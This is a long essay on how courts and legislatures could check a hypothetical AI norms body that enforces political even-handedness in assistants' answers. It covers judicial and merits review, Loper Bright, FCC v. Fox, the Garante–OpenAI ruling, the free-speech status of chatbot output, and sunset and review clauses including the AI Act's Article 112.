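A claimant must first have standing. A developer that would have to retrain its model to comply with an even-handedness rule has an obvious stake. For other claimants, standing depends largely on where they sue. American federal courts require a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court could remedy. English courts require a "sufficient interest" and often accept campaign groups when a case matters to the public. EU courts are stricter about general measures. Since *Plaumann* (1963), most claimants have had to show that a measure singles them out as if it had named them. The Lisbon Treaty later relaxed this requirement for some regulatory acts.

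Deadlines for challenging a regulator's rule vary widely. English claimants must sue promptly and normally within three months, and EU claimants have about two months. American claimants usually have six years, and in *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024) the Supreme Court held that this period starts when the rule injures the claimant. A start-up founded ten years after an even-handedness rule was made could therefore still challenge it in the United States.

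A claimant must show that the regulator broke the law, for example by exceeding its powers, skipping a required step such as consultation, reasoning badly, or violating someone's rights. If the claim succeeds, the court usually cancels the decision and sends it back to the regulator, which may make the same decision again on better grounds. American judges sometimes leave a defective rule in force while the agency repairs it, and since 2022 a statute has allowed English judges to delay a cancellation. Cancelling a rule about AI would change behaviour more slowly than cancelling most rules, because models trained to follow it would keep doing so until their developers changed them.

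Merits review gives the claimant more than judicial review does, because a tribunal considers the evidence afresh and may replace the regulator's decision with its own. For example, Australia's eSafety Commissioner ordered the removal of a post on X in which Chris Elston, a Canadian activist, misgendered an Australian transgender man and suggested that trans people belong in psychiatric wards. On 1 July 2025 the Administrative Review Tribunal (2025) set the order aside and substituted its own decision to refuse a removal notice.

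According to the Australian university UTS (2025), the statutory test in the case was whether an ordinary reasonable person would conclude both that the poster probably intended serious harm to the man and that someone in his position would find the post menacing, harassing or offensive. The tribunal was not satisfied that the first part was met. A court conducting judicial review would have asked only whether the Commissioner had understood the test and could reasonably have reached her conclusion, so she might well have won.

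Merits review could be sensible when a norms body fines a developer over particular answers, since a tribunal can read the answers as well as the regulator can. Merits review of the rule itself would be a mistake, because it would let a tribunal rewrite the definition of "contested" without consulting anyone, even though the legislature gave that task to the regulator.

### How closely judges examine the reasoning

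American courts may set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". The leading explanation of those words is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The federal road safety agency had required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts, then withdrew the requirement because it expected manufacturers to install mostly belts that owners could detach, which might save few lives. The Supreme Court found the withdrawal arbitrary because the agency had not considered requiring airbags, which would have avoided the problem with detachable belts.

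Under *State Farm*, a decision is arbitrary if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not want it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. It is also arbitrary if the explanation is so implausible that neither a difference of opinion nor the agency's expertise could account for it. Lawyers call this "hard look" review. A norms body would fail this review if it treated the voting age as a settled question because a minister wanted it to, or ignored evidence that its rule makes assistants refuse political questions. But judges may not reject a decision just because they would have made a different one.

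English courts traditionally intervened only when a decision was so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could have made it, a test from the *Wednesbury* case of 1947. They now also look for serious flaws in the reasoning, such as a conclusion that does not follow from the evidence. A stricter test, proportionality, applies when a measure limits a right under the European Convention on Human Rights. Under *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013), the court asks whether the aim is important enough to justify limiting the right, whether the measure is rationally connected to the aim, whether a less intrusive measure would have been enough, and whether the benefits outweigh the harm to the people affected.

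The outcome of a challenge to the even-handedness rule could depend on which test the court applies. A developer might propose labelling each assistant's political leaning instead of the rule. Under a rationality test, the norms body would win if a sensible regulator could prefer the rule to labels. Under a proportionality test, it would have to show that labels would not achieve its aim.

When an EU institution has made a complex technical or economic assessment, the EU courts look for a "manifest error". In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), the Court of Justice said that judges must still check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete, and whether it can support the conclusion. For example, judges would not choose between two respectable ways of measuring slant in AI answers, but they could annul a decision based on forty test questions if the regulator had left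 out another sixty that gave the opposite result.

### Who decides what the statute means

A regulator's decision is unlawful if the statute does not allow it, even if the regulator's reasons are excellent. For forty years under *Chevron v. NRDC* (1984), American courts had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. Courts cited the case over 18,000 times, according to *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (Craig, 2025).

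The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges must now find the single best reading of a statute themselves. Congress can still give an agency discretion, and a court then identifies the limits of that discretion and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them. Judkins, a lawyer quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami*, said that a general power to make rules would not be enough to earn deference.

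The wording of the norms body's statute would strongly affect how much judges decide for themselves. If the statute required fairness on "contested political questions" without further detail, judges would decide what "contested" means. If it covered "questions that the body designates as contested, having regard to public opinion and expert agreement", the body would decide which questions are contested, and judges would review how it had applied the two criteria.

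One of the Court's arguments against *Chevron* was that agencies kept changing their interpretations, so nobody could rely on them. Bressman and Stack (2025) examined two decades of regulations that the federal appeals court in Washington had upheld under *Chevron*, and found in *Regulatory Settlement, Stare Decisis, and Loper Bright* that agencies seldom reversed themselves. The Court's argument may apply better to the norms body than to agencies in general, since each new majority would have a political reason to redefine "contested". A judicial definition would prevent this, but only the legislature could then update it.

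It is not yet clear how much *Loper Bright* has hurt agencies. The Center for Progressive Reform's *The Dawn of the Loper Bright Era* covers 91 federal decisions from roughly the first 14 months after the ruling and puts the agencies' win rate at 57%. The rate under *Chevron* was about 70%, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026), which welcomes the fall as the ruling's purpose. Lindsay Clayton, a Justice Department lawyer, told a panel covered by Thomson Reuters that win rates had been "pretty consistent". Lucero's *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says* (January 2026) reported a department lawyer's view that appeals courts had mostly upheld agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes.

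These accounts conflict less than they seem to. If the 91 decisions were a random sample, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way, and agencies that win 57% of the time still win most cases. Win rates also depend on which cases reach court. Challengers may bring weaker cases because they think judges have become friendlier, while agencies may write more cautious rules. *Deference Realities* (2026), which uses a dataset of about 500,000 published cases, warns that simple inferences from win rates can go wrong in many ways. Most rules never reach a judge. A study summarised on the blog Notice & Comment found that almost four-fifths of the 1,870 most important federal rules issued from 1996 to the end of the first Trump administration went unchallenged, although the share that ended up in court had risen.

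### FCC v. Fox: a regulator changes its mind about swearing

American law prohibits "indecent" language on radio and television at times when children are likely to be listening. The Federal Communications Commission enforces the ban, and for decades it mostly tolerated isolated swear words. Under its 2001 guidance, a remark's brevity counted in the broadcaster's favour. In 2003, the singer Bono swore once while accepting a prize at the Golden Globe Awards, which NBC broadcast. The Commission's enforcement staff cleared the broadcast, but in 2004 the commissioners overruled them and declared that even one expletive could be indecent. They did not fine NBC, because the earlier policy would have allowed the remark.

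The Commission then applied the new policy to older broadcasts. Fox had shown two awards ceremonies at which celebrities swore live on stage, Cher in 2002 and Nicole Richie in 2003. The Commission found both broadcasts indecent but again imposed no fine. Fox sued, and in 2007 an appeals court ruled two to one that the Commission had reversed itself without adequate reasons.

In *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned that ruling 5–4. Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion held that an agency does not need better reasons to change a policy than to adopt a new one. The agency must show that it knows it is changing position, and it may not quietly ignore its existing rules. The statute must permit the new policy, and the agency must have good reasons for it and believe it is better, but does not have to convince judges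 that it is.

The agency must explain more when its new policy contradicts factual findings on which it based the old one, or when people have relied heavily on the old policy. Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, thought the Commission should also have explained why it had changed its mind.

The broadcasters complained that the Commission had no data showing that one swear word harms a child. Scalia replied that nobody could run the necessary experiment, which would mean exposing some children to swearing for years and shielding others. He thought it enough to know that children copy what they hear. He distinguished the case from *State Farm*, where the agency could readily have obtained the missing evidence. He also refused to apply a stricter version of the arbitrariness test to rules about speech. A broadcaster that thought the policy violated the constitutional right to free speech would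 have to bring that claim separately.

The case went back to the appeals court, which in 2010 struck down the whole indecency policy as too vague. When the case returned to the Supreme Court, it also covered fines over an ABC broadcast. In February 2003 ABC had shown about seven seconds of a woman's bare buttocks in the police drama *NYPD Blue*, and the Commission had fined 45 stations $27,500 each, nearly $1.24 million in total.

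The broadcasters won without dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2012). Justice Anthony Kennedy explained that a law must give people fair notice of what it forbids, so that they can obey it and officials cannot enforce it arbitrarily. Courts apply this requirement more strictly when speech is involved, because people unsure of the limits will say less than the law allows. When their programmes aired, the broadcasters had no notice that a passing expletive or a moment of nudity could break the rules. The Commission had earlier allowed a broadcast showing bare buttocks for thirty seconds, which it described as "very brief".

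Fox also won, although it had paid no fine. The Commission promised not to hold the two broadcasts against Fox, but the statute allowed it to count past offences when setting future fines, and a finding of indecency could damage Fox's reputation with viewers and advertisers. The Court did not decide whether the new policy violated free speech, and it left the Commission free to keep or revise the policy. More than nine years after the first broadcast, it was still unsettled whether the government may punish a single swear word on television.

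The two judgments would apply quite directly to a norms body that removes the voting age from its list of contested questions. The body would have to announce the change openly and give reasons, but not prove the old list wrong. If it had listed the question because polls were close, it would have to address those polls. It could not fine a developer for answers that the old list permitted.

Notice is harder to define for AI than for television, because developers train a model months before it gives an answer. Suppose a regulator changes its list of norms on 1 March, and a model trained in January breaks the new version on 2 March. The developer could not have known about the change when it trained the model, although it knew by the time the model answered. A short grace period would solve most of this problem, since the developer can adjust the model's standing instructions in days and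 retrain it later.

### Recent cases on speech and AI

Ofcom, the British broadcasting regulator, had a political fairness rule that restricted the use of politicians as newsreaders in news programmes. In 2023 Jacob Rees-Mogg, then a Conservative member of parliament, read out breaking news on his GB News current affairs show, and Ofcom found that the channel had broken the rules. In *GB News v Ofcom* (2025), the High Court cancelled two such findings because Ofcom's broadcasting code treated news and current affairs programmes separately, and Ofcom could not apply the rules for news programmes to part of a current affairs programme. Ofcom then proposed extending the restriction to news in any kind of programme.

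The High Court left Ofcom to decide whether politicians should read the news, but required it to follow the text of its own rules and to consult publicly if it wanted a wider rule. An AI regulator with a rule for "AI assistants" might be similarly tempted to use it against a companion chatbot that volunteers political opinions, and a court would probably require the regulator to amend the rule first.

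The eSafety Commissioner has both won and lost legal challenges. In 2023 her office demanded information from Twitter about its handling of child sexual exploitation material. Twitter's legal entity then merged into X Corp, which argued that the demand no longer bound it. The Full Federal Court dismissed X Corp's appeal on 31 July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Court issued ruling dismissing X Corp's appeal*, the court found that a merger does not release a company from such duties. In another dispute with X, over questions about terrorist material, the Administrative Review Tribunal held that the Commissioner may ask questions but must tie them to the government's published safety expectations. eSafety keeps a public list of these proceedings.

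The tribunal has also held that it could review an informal alert that only told X a post might break X's own terms of service. eSafety appealed, arguing that the tribunal had misunderstood its own jurisdiction. This matters for any regulator of speech. If a norms body can privately suggest that a developer change an AI's answer, and nobody can challenge the suggestion, the body can avoid both its own rules and the courts.

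Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. The Garante alleged that the company had trained the models behind ChatGPT without first identifying a legal basis for using personal data, and had failed to report a data breach, inform users properly or check their ages. OpenAI asked a court to annul the fine or at least reduce it. In March 2025 the court suspended payment on condition that OpenAI guaranteed the full amount.

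On 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome (2026) annulled the Garante's decision against OpenAI because the wrong authority had made it. Under EU data protection law, the authority in the country where a company has its main European establishment leads cross-border cases. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as that establishment in February 2024, after the Garante opened its case but before it decided. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended by then, and it had sent only the continuing ones to Ireland. The judge disagreed, relying on a European Data Protection Board opinion that a case moves to the new lead authority unless a final decision has already been made. She also thought it illogical to settle the nature of each violation before knowing which authority had the power to examine it. She did not rule on OpenAI's nine other grounds,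 including whether the training had been lawful.

The legal commentary *Establish, Then Escape?* criticises the ruling for removing the Garante's power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment, without showing that Ireland had ever acquired that power. About a dozen European authorities are investigating DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with no establishment in the EU. On the court's reasoning, DeepSeek could stop all of these investigations by opening an EU establishment shortly before the authorities decide. The commentary goes too far in claiming that the court dismissed the Garante's distinction without examining it, since the judgment discusses it for several paragraphs. But its concern about a gap in enforcement seems justified, and a legislature that divides powers over AI among several regulators should state which one keeps a case when a company moves.

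### Whether judges' politics affect the result

Courts can hold a regulator to the law only if judges apply it in much the same way whatever their politics. In *The Real World of Arbitrariness Review*, Miles and Sunstein (2008) tested whether federal appeals judges did so in cases from 1996 to 2006. The judges were reviewing decisions by the Environmental Protection Agency and the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions. Miles and Sunstein classed an agency decision as liberal if a company had challenged it and as conservative if a public interest group or union had, then corrected any misclassified cases.

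| Judges appointed by | Votes to uphold liberal decisions | Votes to uphold conservative decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic presidents | 71% | 56% |
| Republican presidents | 58% | 72% |

Appeals judges usually sit in threes. Sunstein and Miles's follow-up, *Depoliticizing Administrative Law* (2008), found that the gap was widest when all three came from the same party. Judges on all-Democratic panels upheld liberal decisions 23 percentage points more often than conservative ones, while those on all-Republican panels upheld liberal decisions 28 points less often. The gap shrank greatly on mixed panels, perhaps because a colleague from the other party points out when the law does not support the result the majority wants.

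The two groups of judges leaned in opposite directions, so a tendency by agencies to make more unlawful decisions in one political direction would not explain both gaps. It could explain one, because one group of judges might have been applying the law correctly. The study covers only disputes that both sides thought worth fighting, where the law is often unclear. Even so, judges of both parties upheld most decisions in either political direction.

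The data are two decades old and concern pollution and labour disputes. Judges probably have stronger feelings about whether an AI assistant should call abortion an open question, so the gap could be wider in a case about the even-handedness rule. Miles and Sunstein saw a strong argument for reducing the role of judges' policy views, perhaps by softening hard look review. Mixed panels would address the problem more directly and leave the scrutiny in place. They would be hard to arrange across a whole court system, as Sunstein and Miles admitted, but much easier for a single regulator whose cases all go to one court.

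### A challenge to the even-handedness rule

If an American developer sued over the rule a week after the norms body adopted it, its lawyers would probably start with the statute. If the legislature had empowered the body to prevent "harmful or deceptive" AI behaviour, they would argue that an honest opinion about the voting age is neither harmful nor deceptive. Under *Loper Bright*, the judges would decide that for themselves. This argument would fail if the statute mentioned political fairness.

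A challenge to the body's reasoning would be less likely to succeed if the body had published a statement separating its factual claims from its value premises. The developer could show that the evidence on persuasion is thin, but the body could cite *Fox* (2009), in which the Supreme Court accepted a common-sense judgement about how swearing affects children because better data were unobtainable. Researchers can, however, run randomised experiments on adults who talk to political chatbots, so a court might well expect the body to have commissioned some.

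Vagueness would be a more serious problem. A developer can't tell from the words "contested" and "main positions" whether an assistant must include a view that 8% of the public holds. The norms body could publish a list of contested questions, a threshold for "main" and several hundred marked examples, and could offer to rule on doubtful cases in advance. Developers could then train their models on the examples and ignore everything else. The body could limit this by giving only a warning for a first breach on a question outside the list.

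The free speech claim could defeat the rule altogether in the United States. The First Amendment bars the government from abridging "the freedom of speech", and the rule would tell a private company which political content its product must include. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. The Court had upheld a fairness rule for broadcasters in *Red Lion v. FCC* (1969), largely because broadcast frequencies were scarce. AI assistants do not use a comparably scarce public resource.

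The outcome therefore depends on whether an assistant's answer is protected speech, which the Supreme Court has not decided. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court treated a social media company's choices about which posts to show as expression. The majority also said that Texas could not restrict those choices only to correct what the state saw as an imbalance of views, which makes a rule meant to ensure balance harder to defend. But the majority expressly left open whether feeds that respond only to users' behaviour are also expression.

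Lower courts have been hesitant to treat chatbot output and content recommendations as protected speech. In May 2025, in a suit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida said she was not prepared, at that early stage, to treat a companion chatbot's output as speech. In August 2026, a federal court in San Jose refused requests from several large technology companies in a case about recommended content. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) attacked the ruling for protecting a platform's decision to block speech but not its decision to recommend it. OpenAI has raised the First Amendment in a suit by the widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University. She answers that free speech cannot shield the company's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

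Barthold (2026) argues in *AI and the First Amendment* that AI output is speech, not conduct, and that protecting it is clearly better than letting the government decide which answers an AI may give. On a September 2026 panel (transcribed by NetCaucus, 2026), Megan Iorio, a lawyer at the privacy group EPIC, said that some of what developers do when they build a chatbot is expressive, but that it is wrong to treat all or none of it as speech. She agreed that governments will want to control which viewpoints people see, and said this is probably the largest First Amendment danger in the field.

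Her approach would probably protect the part of an assistant that the even-handedness rule regulates. A developer that writes down how its model should discuss abortion, and trains the model accordingly, makes a choice much like an editor's. The case for protection is weaker when a slant comes from the training data and nobody at the company intended it. Users also have a right to receive information, which does not depend on whether a machine can speak. If a court accepted any of these arguments, the norms body would have to show that the rule serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary, a test that laws about political content rarely pass.

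European courts would be more receptive to the rule. In *NIT v. Moldova* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights found no violation of free expression when Moldova's broadcasting regulator withdrew a television channel's licence for repeatedly biased news. Licensed television differs from an assistant that a user chooses to consult, and judges would still examine whether the regulator was independent and the penalty proportionate, but they would not start by assuming that a government should not require balance.

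### Who can sue over a slight shift in millions of conversations

The developer in this example clearly has standing, but someone who thinks the norms body enforces the rule too weakly would find standing much harder to establish. Suppose a popular assistant describes one party's policies a little more warmly than the other's, and this changes the vote of one user in a thousand. Among ten million users, that is 10,000 votes, which could decide a close election. Yet each user can show only a 0.1% chance that the slant affected her, and those it did affect will mostly believe good arguments persuaded them.

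American courts have refused to let large numbers make up for this. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), environmental groups challenged rules on logging in national forests. One group had some 700,000 members, and the dissenting justices thought it very likely that the rules would harm at least a few of them. The majority required the group to name a member who would be harmed. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users claimed that federal officials had pressed platforms to suppress their posts. The Court found that they had not shown which restrictions came from the officials and which from the platforms' own policies. A user who sued the norms body would face the same problem, because the developer's choices come between the regulator and the answer she received. American courts also presume that they may not review an agency's decision to take no enforcement action.

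As a result, lawsuits against the norms body, like complaints to a committee, would mostly challenge strict enforcement. Legal advice to avoid being sued would in effect be advice to be lenient with developers. English law would reduce the imbalance, since a campaign group with a serious record on the subject would probably have a sufficient interest to bring a claim.

Legislatures can make standing to sue easier to establish, even in the United States. In *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), voters had standing because they lacked information that, in their view, the law required a lobbying group to publish. If a statute gave everyone a right to the norms body's test results for each AI assistant, anyone refused them could sue without proving that an assistant's answer had changed her mind. The statute could also let designated organisations demand an investigation and, by a deadline,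 a reasoned reply that a court could review. British law similarly lets certain groups bring "super-complaints" about online safety to Ofcom.

### Would judges end up choosing the values?

Judges who can strike down a definition of "contested" have some power over what replaces it. They are unelected, like the norms body's members, and know less about AI. Judging by the voting figures, their politics would probably influence at least some of their decisions. Legislators who kept the definition away from ministers might therefore have given control of it to a panel of three judges.

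The usual view is that judges check how a regulator reached its decision and leave the decision itself to the regulator. In *Arbitrariness Review and Climate Change*, Sunstein (2022) describes arbitrariness review at its best as a way to combine reason-giving with political accountability. He thinks an agency must say more than "elections have consequences". *Fox* (2009) supports the usual view of the judges' role, because the majority accepted a contestable judgement about decency without asking whether the justices shared it. *GB News* also supports it, because Ofcom could still pursue the policy it wanted after the ruling.

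This answer works well for arbitrariness review but less well for the other grounds. After *Loper Bright*, a court that finds the best reading of "contested" decides what the word means, and a court that weighs benefits against harms in a proportionality test makes a judgement about values. Legislators can correct the first kind of decision by amending the statute. Parliament can also override a British court's judgment on Convention rights, at the risk of losing later in Strasbourg. When the US Supreme Court strikes down a rule under the First Amendment, Congress cannot reverse it by ordinary law. In that one situation the objection is largely right, because the Court would be enforcing its own value choice that companies and their users should settle what an assistant says about politics without government involvement.

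## Sunset, reauthorization and review clauses

A court can cancel an unlawful rule, but a lawful rule that nobody challenges may stay in force long after the reasons for it have gone. Repealing it takes votes and floor time that legislators usually want for something else. Under a sunset clause, the arrangement ends unless legislators renew it, so the regulator has to justify itself to them as the expiry date approaches.

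### What can expire

Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, traced such clauses back to America's colonial legislatures. His examples show how much depends on what exactly expires.

Some sunset clauses end a whole body. Congress created the Federal Energy Administration in 1974 with an end date of 30 June 1976, then extended it to the end of 1977. If the AI norms body expired this way, nobody would be left to enforce its rules, even if they remained law.

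A legislature can also make a power expire unless it is renewed. A 1978 US law allowed the appointment of an independent counsel, a prosecutor outside the normal chain of command, to investigate senior officials. Congress gave the law five years, renewed it several times and finally let it lapse in 1999, soon after an independent counsel's investigation had led to President Clinton's impeachment. Ordinary prosecutors continued their work after the law lapsed. Politicians whom an independent counsel might one day investigate had decided whether to renew the law. Politicians deciding whether to renew the norms body would have a similar stake, because its norms could affect how AI assistants describe them.

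An expiring budget authorization has much weaker effects than a sunset clause. In the United States, Congress typically creates a programme in one law and uses another to recommend how much money the committees that allocate funds should provide, often for only a few years. The programme remains lawful after that recommendation expires.

A single rule can also expire, and its expiry date can be a partisan choice. The Sedition Act of 1798 punished false and malicious writing against the government, but only until 3 March 1801, the day before the next presidential term began. The party that passed the Act could therefore use it against critics with little risk that a new president would use it against that party.

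Unlike with a sunset or reauthorization clause, nothing ends under a review clause if the review is late or careless. Since 1998, for example, the Federal Communications Commission has had to consider in every even-numbered year whether competition has made its rules for telecommunications companies unnecessary, but any rule it overlooks stays in force.

### The Texas process

Colorado passed a general sunset law for state agencies in 1976, and Texas followed in 1977. Another 34 states have since adopted some version, according to the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *What does "Sunset" mean?*. Many states soon lost interest. Gersen found that reviews took agencies and committees a lot of time and seemed to bring few benefits. Texas continued its reviews, with a permanent staff to conduct them.

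A Texas agency typically comes up for renewal every 12 years. *Sunset in Texas* (2025), published by the state's sunset commission, describes the process. The agency first writes a self-evaluation. The commission's staff then study the agency, take confidential comments from anyone who deals with it, and publish a report that first addresses whether the state still needs it. The commission, which consists of five senators, five representatives and two members of the public, holds a hearing where the agency replies and anyone may testify, then votes on recommendations at a second meeting. The recommendations go into a bill, which the legislature may amend and the governor may veto. If no bill passes, the agency is abolished and has up to a year to wind down. The commission does not take up individual cases, which keeps the review away from decisions the agency has yet to make.

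By 2025 the commission had reviewed 603 agencies and programmes, of which Texas had abolished 42 (7%) and merged another 54 (9%). The process has changed agencies far more often than it has ended them. Since 2001 the legislature has passed 80% of the commission's recommendations for new law, including a set that cut the number of types of alcohol licences and permits from 75 to 36. The commission itself estimates that the process has produced $1.1 billion in savings and extra revenue since 1985. Almost all of the latest addition to that total comes from a forecast of how quickly prisons will place inmates in rehabilitation programmes.

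A body can also expire while its work continues. Reviewers found that the Texas Lottery Commission had often been passive in critical functions and had no clear vision for its future. In 2025 legislators declined to pass either bill to renew it, and it expired on 1 September. A separate law moved the lottery to the state's licensing department and gave the lottery a new expiry date in 2029.

The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues that special interests have used sunset bills to enlarge government because legislators treat them as bills they must pass. The same concern applies to any bill with a deadline. A developer that could never get Parliament to debate an exemption for voice assistants might get one added to the norms body's renewal bill with little scrutiny.

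### Deadlines without consequences

The US Congress often misses its own reauthorization deadlines. The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) counted 1,447 budget authorizations that had expired before the 2026 financial year began. Congress still provided $494 billion that year for activities covered by 512 of them. The National Taxpayers Union's *Zombie Programs and a $500 Billion Oversight Failure* reported similar figures for 2024, with $516 billion spent on 491 expired authorizations. The rules of both chambers can block spending that lacks a current authorization, but members have often waived them.

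The laws that created these programmes usually have no end date, and Congress still votes on most of the money every year, so "zombie" is too strong a word for them. But the count shows that a date alone will not make legislators reconsider a programme if they can keep funding it without doing so. If only the norms body's budget authorization expired, Congress could fund the body for decades without ever discussing whether the even-handedness rule was a good idea.

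### For and against temporary laws

Alexander Hamilton made an early case for expiry in 1787. The proposed US Constitution limited army funding to two years at a time, and he argued that this would oblige Congress to reconsider the army regularly and vote on it in public, giving the opposition a fixed occasion to warn people. Gersen thought this plausible but not obviously right, since a future legislature could repeal a very bad law anyway, and legislators might pass a temporary one with less thought.

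His own case rests more on information. Legislators who must decide twice know more the second time, and any panic after a disaster may have faded. He would therefore make temporary laws the normal choice for newly recognised risks. He also disputes that they take more effort. Supporters of a permanent law have to defend it against attempts at repeal every year, whereas opponents of a three-year law can wait for it to expire. Much of the political work moves to the year of expiry, and the total may be higher or lower than for a permanent law.

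Temporary laws also protect the legislature's control over what it has delegated. During the first Congress, Elbridge Gerry pointed out that if a law had no end date, the president or a single chamber could block its repeal. Adler and Walker (2020) also worry that agencies may use old statutes to deal with problems that the legislators who passed them never considered. The norms body might one day use a statute written for chatbots to regulate household robots, and a renewal vote would let legislators decide whether they want that.

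In *Lasting Legislation*, Kysar (2011) rejects most of this. Congress enforces its own procedures, so it can evade the discipline that expiry dates are supposed to impose. American tax law had fewer than two dozen expiring provisions in the early 1990s, but a 2010 list had 251, partly because an officially temporary tax cut looks cheaper under budget rules. Kysar also doubts that lawmakers can tell in advance how long a law should last, or that interest groups will let them use what they learn. Each approaching deadline lets legislators extract more support from the groups that depend on renewal. Expiry dates also make it hard for companies to plan, and they let the majority that wrote the law influence what later majorities must spend their time on.

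Her evidence comes largely from taxation, where expiry dates help to hide costs. The even-handedness rule costs the treasury very little, so legislators would not have that motive for adding an expiry date. Her points about lobbying and planning still apply. AI developers could afford to lobby legislators before every renewal, and a company may not hire people to test for slant if the rule could expire within a year.

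Kysar accepts that her objections are weaker for emergencies and experiments, so she and Gersen disagree little about a first attempt to regulate something new. The legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás, in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), distinguishes the sunset clause from the experimental law, which applies for a limited time to a limited group and ends with an evaluation. An experimental even-handedness rule might cover only the largest assistants for two years. The legislature would learn more from this than from a rule that covered every assistant and then expired, because it could compare the largest assistants with the smaller ones, though imperfectly.

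### How the default favours opponents

Suppose the norms body can be renewed only with the approval of a committee, two chambers and a president, and each approval is 90% likely. If the four decisions are independent, the chance of renewal is 0.9^4, or about 66%, so a body with wide support at every stage would still lapse about one time in three. Its chance of surviving two renewals would be only 43%. For a single renewal to be 90% likely, each approval would have to be about 97% likely.

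If the body were permanent, its opponents would need the same four approvals to abolish it. With a 10% chance at each stage, they would succeed with probability 0.1^4, or 1 in 10,000. Both calculations assume the same support for the body and differ only in the default outcome.

The four decisions needed for renewal are not independent in practice. When one party controls every stage, they tend to go the same way. If each decision has a 90% chance of approval, renewal would succeed 90% of the time if all four always agreed, and 60% of the time if no two ever refused on the same occasion. Bodies reviewed in Texas have survived more often than either figure, with only 7% of reviews ending in abolition, although some of those bodies could not legally be abolished. Most legislators do not want to lose the nursing board, so they bargain until a bill passes.

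Bargaining over reauthorization can weaken a regulator's independence. A single chamber that can end the norms body by failing to renew it can demand something for its vote, such as a shorter list of contested questions. The body's members might also make such concessions before anyone asks. A sunset clause would also give a hostile government an easy way to remove them. Hungary had to pass a constitutional reform to remove its data protection supervisor before his term ended, but a government with a sunset clause could let the body's authorization expire.

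### The AI Act's review clause

The EU's AI Act has review dates but no general expiry date, so it stays in force whatever the reviews conclude. The European Commission's *Article 112* page gives the timetable. Every year the Commission must assess whether to amend the list of banned AI practices and the list of high-risk uses, which carry extra duties. By 2 August 2028 it must evaluate whether the AI Office has enough powers. By 2 August 2029, and every four years after that, it must report on the whole Act and propose amendments where appropriate. It must also assess enforcement by 2 August 2031. The Commission is rather close to what it reviews, since the AI Office is part of the Commission and designs the method for the reviews.

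The Commission adopted the first annual review, its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), on 20 May 2026, more than 21 months after the Act entered into force. It had consulted national governments at meetings in May and June 2025, where most of those present saw no need to change the list of bans. An annual review can easily come too early to yield any lessons, and those present had little evidence to judge by because the bans had applied only since February 2025 and enforcement had not begun.

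Meanwhile, legislators were amending the Act by another route. The Commission proposed a package of amendments on 19 November 2025, and Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, agreed on it on 7 May 2026 (Fazlioglu, *Rewriting the rules of AI*, 2026), 13 days before the first annual review appeared. The package, the first formal set of amendments to the Act, took effect on 27 July (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

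The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) bans AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, if they are meant for that purpose or lack reasonable safeguards against it. The bans have applied since 2 December. It also postpones the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028. Its preamble mentions the Article 112 duty to keep the list of bans under review, which may have helped the case for adding to the list. But the postponement took effect six days before the high-risk duties were due to begin, while the technical standards that companies needed were late. That automatic start date probably hurried legislators more than any duty to write a report.

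The Act does contain one kind of expiry date, which applies to the Commission's powers to amend parts of the Act, such as the list of high-risk uses. These powers last five years and renew automatically for another five unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before they expire. Either institution may also revoke them at any time, but amendments already in force remain valid.

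### Making expiry less dangerous

The table applies the earlier assumptions to several designs. Each required approval is 90% likely, each chamber with the power to object has a 10% chance of doing so, and all decisions are independent.

| Design | If legislators do nothing | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sunset with four approvals | The body lapses | 66% |
| Guaranteed vote in both chambers, with no committee stage | The vote happens anyway | 73% |
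| One-year continuation, then a second attempt | The body lapses a year later | 88% |
| Automatic renewal unless either chamber objects | The body continues | 81% |
| Automatic renewal unless both chambers object | The body continues | 99% |

A guaranteed vote would stop a committee from blocking a renewal bill by not acting on it. Senator Edward Kennedy proposed something similar for federal agencies in 1979, with an automatic vote if committees failed to act within a year, but Congress never passed a general sunset law. Temporary continuation gives negotiators more time. In late 2005, Congress extended parts of the USA PATRIOT Act, its main response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, for three months before renewing most of them in March 2006. The 88% in the table is optimistic, because whoever refused the first time will often refuse again. Legislators can also get into the habit of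 extending a law instead of reviewing it.

Automatic renewal is the best protection against legislative neglect, but if one chamber's objection is enough to block it, a hostile chamber can still end the regulator's mandate. Requiring both chambers to object protects the regulator much better, but the clause then hardly differs from a permanent statute.

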